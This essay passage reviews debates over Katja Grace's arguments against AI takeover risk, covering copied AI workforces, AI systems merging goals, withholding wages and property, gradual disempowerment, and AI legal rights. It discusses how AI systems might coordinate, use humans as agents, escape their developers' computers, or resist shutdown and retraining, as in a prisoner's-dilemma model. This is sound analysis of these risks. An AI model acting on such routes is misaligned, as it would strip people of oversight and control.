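This reply does not dispute Grace's account of human success. She could accept nearly all of it, since she allows that AI systems might take power in the long run as they get stronger. The disagreement is about how much the early stage helps. One reader told Jenner and Treutlein that the level of ability an AI needs for a takeover will rise, because people will get better at controlling AI and can use some systems to keep others in check. He compared this to soldiers, who are vastly more powerful with modern weapons than with swords, but none of whom can conquer the world alone, because the other side has modern weapons too. Jenner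 and Treutlein answered that they expect AI to improve much faster than people improve at dealing with it.

Events in 2026 support them on speed, at least in mathematics. Earlier that year, a member of staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), is dated 10 August and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Just over three months later, Alpöge had the complete proof. If other abilities improve this quickly, AI could be only slightly better than people for too short a time for institutions to learn much from it.

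### Faster minds and more of them

Several readers of the essay on LessWrong objected that Grace had left out speed. An AI no cleverer than a person, but thinking a thousand times faster, would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. It might be more like a small civilisation than a person. These readers accept that power comes from large amounts of accumulated work, but deny that one machine must be too small to supply it. Grace's summary leaves room for such a machine by making an exception for society-scale entities.

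By headcount alone, a mind a thousand times faster than a person is still only 1% of the Manhattan Project. It would have advantages that a thousand people lack, because it wouldn't need meetings and could follow one long chain of reasoning without handing it over to anyone. It would also spend a lot of time waiting. Suppose that a share *s* of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on things like building, shipping and running experiments. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

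1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With *k* at 1,000, the project goes about twice as fast if half the time is spent thinking, and about 91 times as fast if 99% is. Grace makes the same point without the formula when she predicts that science will become lightning fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck. She doesn't expect medicine to speed up that much. A reader objected that with good enough simulations, thinking could replace many medical experiments. That would raise *s*, and raising *s* from 50% to 99% speeds up the project far more than any further increase in thinking speed would.

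The fact that AI can be copied is a more serious problem for her argument. Nearly three months before her essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. A workforce of 300 million copies would be 3,000 times the size of the Manhattan Project's.

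Karnofsky's estimate rests on guesses about how much computing human-level AI would need, and it could be wrong by a large factor. Even if it is a hundred times too high, that still leaves 30 Manhattan Projects. His argument is consistent with everything Grace says about the power of large groups, and adds that AI will come in large groups. Grace agrees that total capability matters. She writes that AI systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, and that systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably can. She objects that the basic case doesn't establish where the first superhuman systems will fall between these two levels.

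Copies have limits. They add a lot to work that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts and less to work that depends on the single best effort, because a million copies of the same mind may all get stuck in the same place. They would also have to wait for the same factories. And Karnofsky's huge workforce threatens humanity only if a large part of it works together against human wishes.

### Could AI systems merge?

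Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, thought Grace had overlooked how well AI systems might work together. He raised this in a 2022 conversation with Ronny Fernandez, who liked her essay more than he did. Large companies don't take over the world, Erdil said, partly because they are bad at coordinating, even internally. AI systems with different goals could do something that people can't. They could give each goal a weight, combine them, and build a new system to pursue the mixture. If one system wants to maximise U₁ and another U₂, the new one maximises

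*w*U₁ + (1 − *w*)U₂

where the weight *w* reflects what each side brings to the deal. The old systems then shut down, and neither has to worry that its partner will cheat later.

Fernandez doubted that they could trust the result. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can identify a network's goal from the numbers inside it. A network might understand itself no better than people understand it. If it could build a successor only by training another network, it wouldn't know whether the new system had the intended goal, which is the problem human developers face now. Erdil replied that an AI would at least know that its own training process had once produced something with its goals, and could repeat the process. Fernandez still expected the problem to be about as hard for AI systems as for us.

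Fernandez seems right about the merger, at least for early systems. But he agreed with Erdil that AI systems will quite plausibly coordinate better than people do. They don't need a perfect contract for that, since human companies get by with imperfect ones. Copies of one model may not need to negotiate much if they have the same goals. Keeping a plot secret would be harder. Military coups often fail because the plotters can't be sure who will back them, and AI systems under observation would have a similar problem.

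Erdil and Karnofsky both accept Grace's view that coordination is a source of power, and both expect AI systems to coordinate better than humans. That is also Grace's best guess. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but he didn't think her arguments were the reason to be calm.

### What AI can inherit

A group of AI systems also needs knowledge to work with. Mathematics suits them unusually well because mathematicians publish most of what they know. Other knowledge is harder to get from text. Franklin's crew starved with an extensive library on board, and the Polar Inuit couldn't rebuild the kayaks they remembered. People learn many skills by watching an expert, trying for themselves and being corrected. Firms also have habits that their own staff couldn't fully explain.

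Grace doesn't think this gap has to last. She expects AI systems with the same opportunities as humans to have access to habits, people and factories too. An AI that works in an office for a year can learn things nobody there wrote down, which it couldn't learn just by reading about offices.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, take Grace's emphasis on shared knowledge further. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. On this view, it is a mistake to think of a model as an individual mind that might out-think us, or to compare one AI with one genius. This describes well how a model gets its knowledge, but it explains less convincingly what models can do with that knowledge after 2026, such as proving a famous conjecture, which no library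 or market has done.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also emphasizes culture but draws nearly the opposite lesson. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he argues that people pay too much attention to how clever a single AI will be and too little to the advantages AIs will have collectively. A company can't duplicate its best engineer, and a new employee takes years to learn what the old one knew. If the engineer were an AI, the company could make as many copies as it could afford, each with all the original's unwritten knowledge, so it would have to train only one.

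This is probably the best reply to Grace's worry about missing information, and it is fully consistent with her premise. If human success came from passing on knowledge, then a system that can pass on all of its knowledge at once, without loss, should do very well. The reply depends on AI systems being able to keep what they learn on the job in a form that developers can copy, and on somebody letting the first system into the factory to learn the work.

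## Can people withhold power from AI systems?

The second half of Grace's argument is about permission. Even an AI that has learned everything a good engineer knows can't run a factory unless somebody gives it the job. Grace points out that a person's power varies enormously with their place in society, including whether anyone employs, pays or listens to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. If AI systems also get most of their power by dealing with society, people can limit that power by refusing them a place in it.

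### Work without wages

Grace expects AI systems' intellectual work to be sold like anyone else's, because a clever AI would have little reason to keep its ideas to itself. Most of the benefit would then go to society, and an AI would become more powerful mainly through its pay.

An AI system probably won't be paid. Employers have to pay people to get them to turn up, whereas training already makes an AI do its work. Humans would probably also own the systems and collect the earnings. A talented person who starts with nothing can save part of a salary, invest it and eventually fund a political campaign. An unpaid AI can't do this, even if it becomes ten times as productive, because it has no salary to save.

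Grace notes one way an AI could gain power even if people try to withhold it. An AI that writes advertisements might find wording that sells the product and also slightly furthers its own goals, gaining a little influence without earning anything.

Two of these steps are predictions that selling ideas will be more attractive than hoarding them and that AI systems will work without pay. The others depend on choices that people could reverse. A legislature could pass a law letting AI systems own property, probably after a long public argument. A company could decide in an afternoon to give an AI a budget and stop checking how it spends the money.

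### Intelligence against other advantages

The basic case assumes that greater intelligence eventually beats a head start in money, allies and social standing. Grace knows of no reason to think so. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. She separates two assumptions about a pair of imagined rivals, Charlotte and David. One is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, her share will keep growing. The other is that her share will grow if she is smarter, even when David has more of everything else.

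The second assumption would be right if intelligence gave Charlotte a steady advantage in growth. Suppose she starts with 1% of their combined wealth and it grows by 10% a year, while David's 99% grows by 5%. She catches up after about 99 years, but never does if someone else collects her earnings. So a gradual economic takeover depends on how large the advantage is and whether AI systems can keep what they gain, and the basic case includes no estimate of either.

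Employers also have their own reasons to withhold power from AI systems. A slightly misaligned system does the job slightly worse, and even a perfectly aligned one is risky to use if nobody can verify its alignment. Grace expects some employers to prefer people with simpler tools where trust matters, but she adds that AI's usefulness may outweigh the risk. Employers will also worry less about harm to other people than about harm to themselves, so their caution will protect others less.

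In the world Grace describes for this gap, AI systems don't own property, vote or earn wages, and people regard them with suspicion. But they are very persuasive, and nobody can stop them from communicating. They claim to be an oppressed minority, and people are in constant danger of handing them power as a result. People hold back mainly because everyone understands how bad the systems' goals are. This defence is fragile, because a misaligned system that has been pleasant and useful for ten years won't seem to have bad goals.

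In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argued for limiting AI's power instead of its intelligence. The disagreement is mostly about whether such limits would last.

### Working inside a human economy

The reader who compared AI systems to modern soldiers made a related point in the comments on *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), by Jenner and Treutlein. An AI might serve its own interests best by working for people, since people own most of the property and an attempt to seize power could fail. The reader found this the most compelling point in Grace's case against step III, the claim that AI could take control from humans.

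The reader admitted that small forces have sometimes conquered large societies. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern army could probably do it with far fewer. The Inca had no time to catch up with Spanish weapons, so the example is alarming if AI improves quickly. It also partly supports Grace, because the Spanish arrived just after a civil war and relied heavily on local allies, and an AI with no allies would be in a much weaker position.

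Jenner and Treutlein agreed that they hadn't dealt with this well, and gave two answers. The first was that the argument doesn't apply to a fast takeoff, which would leave society no time to adapt. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 30% likely can therefore take comfort from the argument in at most the other 70% of cases. The reader was sceptical of a takeoff in under six months, but worried that society might adapt too slowly even with years of warning.

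Their other answer is more damaging to Grace's argument because it doesn't require a fast takeoff or any coordination among AI systems. It comes from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In its scenario, AI systems break no laws that anyone notices and humans own the whole economy on paper, but people find it harder and harder to get the outcomes they want. Christiano argues that this happens because machine learning makes us better at getting "what we can measure". For instance, a government that asks AI to improve hospital ratings might get happier survey answers without healthier patients. Every step of Grace's argument could hold in this world, with AI systems having no wages, property or votes, and humans could still lose control of the future.

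The reader wasn't sure this would be worse than the present. People already live among companies and governments that are smarter than they are and sometimes trick them, and most are still far better off than people in the Stone Age, who controlled their surroundings more directly. Jenner and Treutlein replied that this may be true only up to a point. Pursuing measurable substitutes for what we want may help at first but do harm as AI gets better at it. AI that protects people from manipulation may or may not keep up with AI that manipulates them.

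### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why legal ownership may not keep people in charge. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to run them. Coffee is easy to buy because customers have money, mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, most of that income will stop going to workers.

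This makes Grace's point about owners less comforting. If the owners of AI systems get the proceeds, the systems don't, but neither do the many people who own no AI and live on wages. Even the owners might lose control. Firms that let AI make decisions quickly will tend to beat firms that wait for human approval, so owners will feel pressure to stop requiring it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that capital doesn't guarantee power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost ground to entrepreneurs.

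Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to please its citizens. Sharing out the profits would reduce poverty, but it would also make citizens depend on the government while the government depended less on them. Norway is a counterexample in that it was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs Norwegians to staff its army and tax office.

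The same dependence may explain why corporations haven't taken over. Grace rewrites the basic case with corporations in place of AI systems. They pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. If the reason is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, she thinks the argument about AI should include this reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* in effect includes it. A company whose managers and workers were all AI systems would lose the restraint that human staff provide, even if its shareholders were still human.

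Kulveit and colleagues consider, among other remedies, limiting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets, which would deliberately preserve the situation Grace describes. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because people will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become the richest. They give good reasons to think that keeping power from AI systems will take continuing effort, and that this effort will get more expensive as the systems become more useful. Grace's argument, by contrast, seems to imply that AI systems will lack power unless someone decides to grant it.

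Their scenario has its own weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption could fail, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and political calm, and a society in which most people have lost their income may not supply these reliably. A crisis could interrupt the process and give people another chance to change course, but it could also persuade a frightened government to hand over more decisions to AI.

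### What enforcement would take

Another reader of Grace's essay, in a reply on LessWrong, accepted that people might keep AI systems subordinate during a slow takeoff, but thought it would require harsh rules. Governments would have to ban or severely restrict AI systems that operate freely, and stop AI systems from holding large fortunes, for example in cryptocurrency. They would also have to stop AI systems from using people as agents, so they would need to be able to tell whether any sufficiently powerful person was acting for an AI, either because of blackmail or out of sincere conviction. The rules would have to apply worldwide, since anyone who broke them could make a lot of money. Governments might even have to keep AI systems off the open internet.

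The rule about human agents seems the hardest to enforce. A politician who takes an AI's advice because it is usually good looks much like one who has become its agent, and even the politician may not know which is true. Anti-corruption laws would help little, because investigators usually look for a payment and there may not be one.

Still, the reader's list applies to AI systems that are already free. If a system runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can watch what it does and switch it off, without needing a police force to examine politicians' minds. Withholding power is therefore much easier before a system escapes or its owner stops supervising it.

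### AI systems as property

So far, the law is as Grace expected. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes today's AI systems as the property of the companies that create them, with no legal rights or duties. An AI can't enforce a contract in court, and it has no wages or savings of its own.

An AI system can control money it doesn't legally own, though, as when an agent pays a company's suppliers from the company's account. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. These figures would be a better test of Grace's prediction than a list of what AI systems legally own.

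Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that denying AI systems all rights may be dangerous. Suppose a system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%. The owner will want to reprogram it or switch it off, and the system will want to prevent that, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. Each side then has a reason to strike first. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a war. Here is an example with invented payoffs, the humans' first:

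| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Threatening to punish the AI won't help much, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Promising not to switch it off may not help either, because people can't credibly commit to that as AI becomes more capable, and the promise benefits the AI only at people's expense.

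Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. The two sides could then make billions of ordinary deals, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure, though a peace treaty would be unenforceable because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. Suppose that trade adds 5 to each side's payoff when both stay peaceful. A side that expects peace then has no reason to attack first, because peace is now worth 8 and attacking a peaceful partner still gets only 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1 rather than 0, so trade doesn't guarantee peace.

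This proposal would remove the disadvantages that Grace's argument relies on. An AI with property and enforceable contracts could save, invest and hire people, and Charlotte's wealth could compound. The two views fit different stages. Refusing rights seems sensible while people can reliably control a system, but more dangerous once it could seriously resist. It is hard to know when that has changed, and by then the AI would have a strong bargaining position.

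Peace through trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. If an hour of an AI's time can produce $1,000 of drug research, the AI would do better to pay a person to do its bookkeeping than to spend that hour on it. But this works only while AI labour is scarce. If another hour of computing costs $2, nobody needs to pay a person more than about $2 for bookkeeping that a computer could do in that hour. Trade at that price could still benefit both sides, but the pay would be too low to live on, and the gains would give an AI little reason to keep the peace.

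Others worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time, and that courts have decades of experience in balancing them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm, so safety and rights may not conflict. That argument might work for a pause while engineers investigate. It works less well for the system in Salib and Goldstein's example, whose owner wants to replace its goals, because switching it back on afterwards would do little to advance its old goals.
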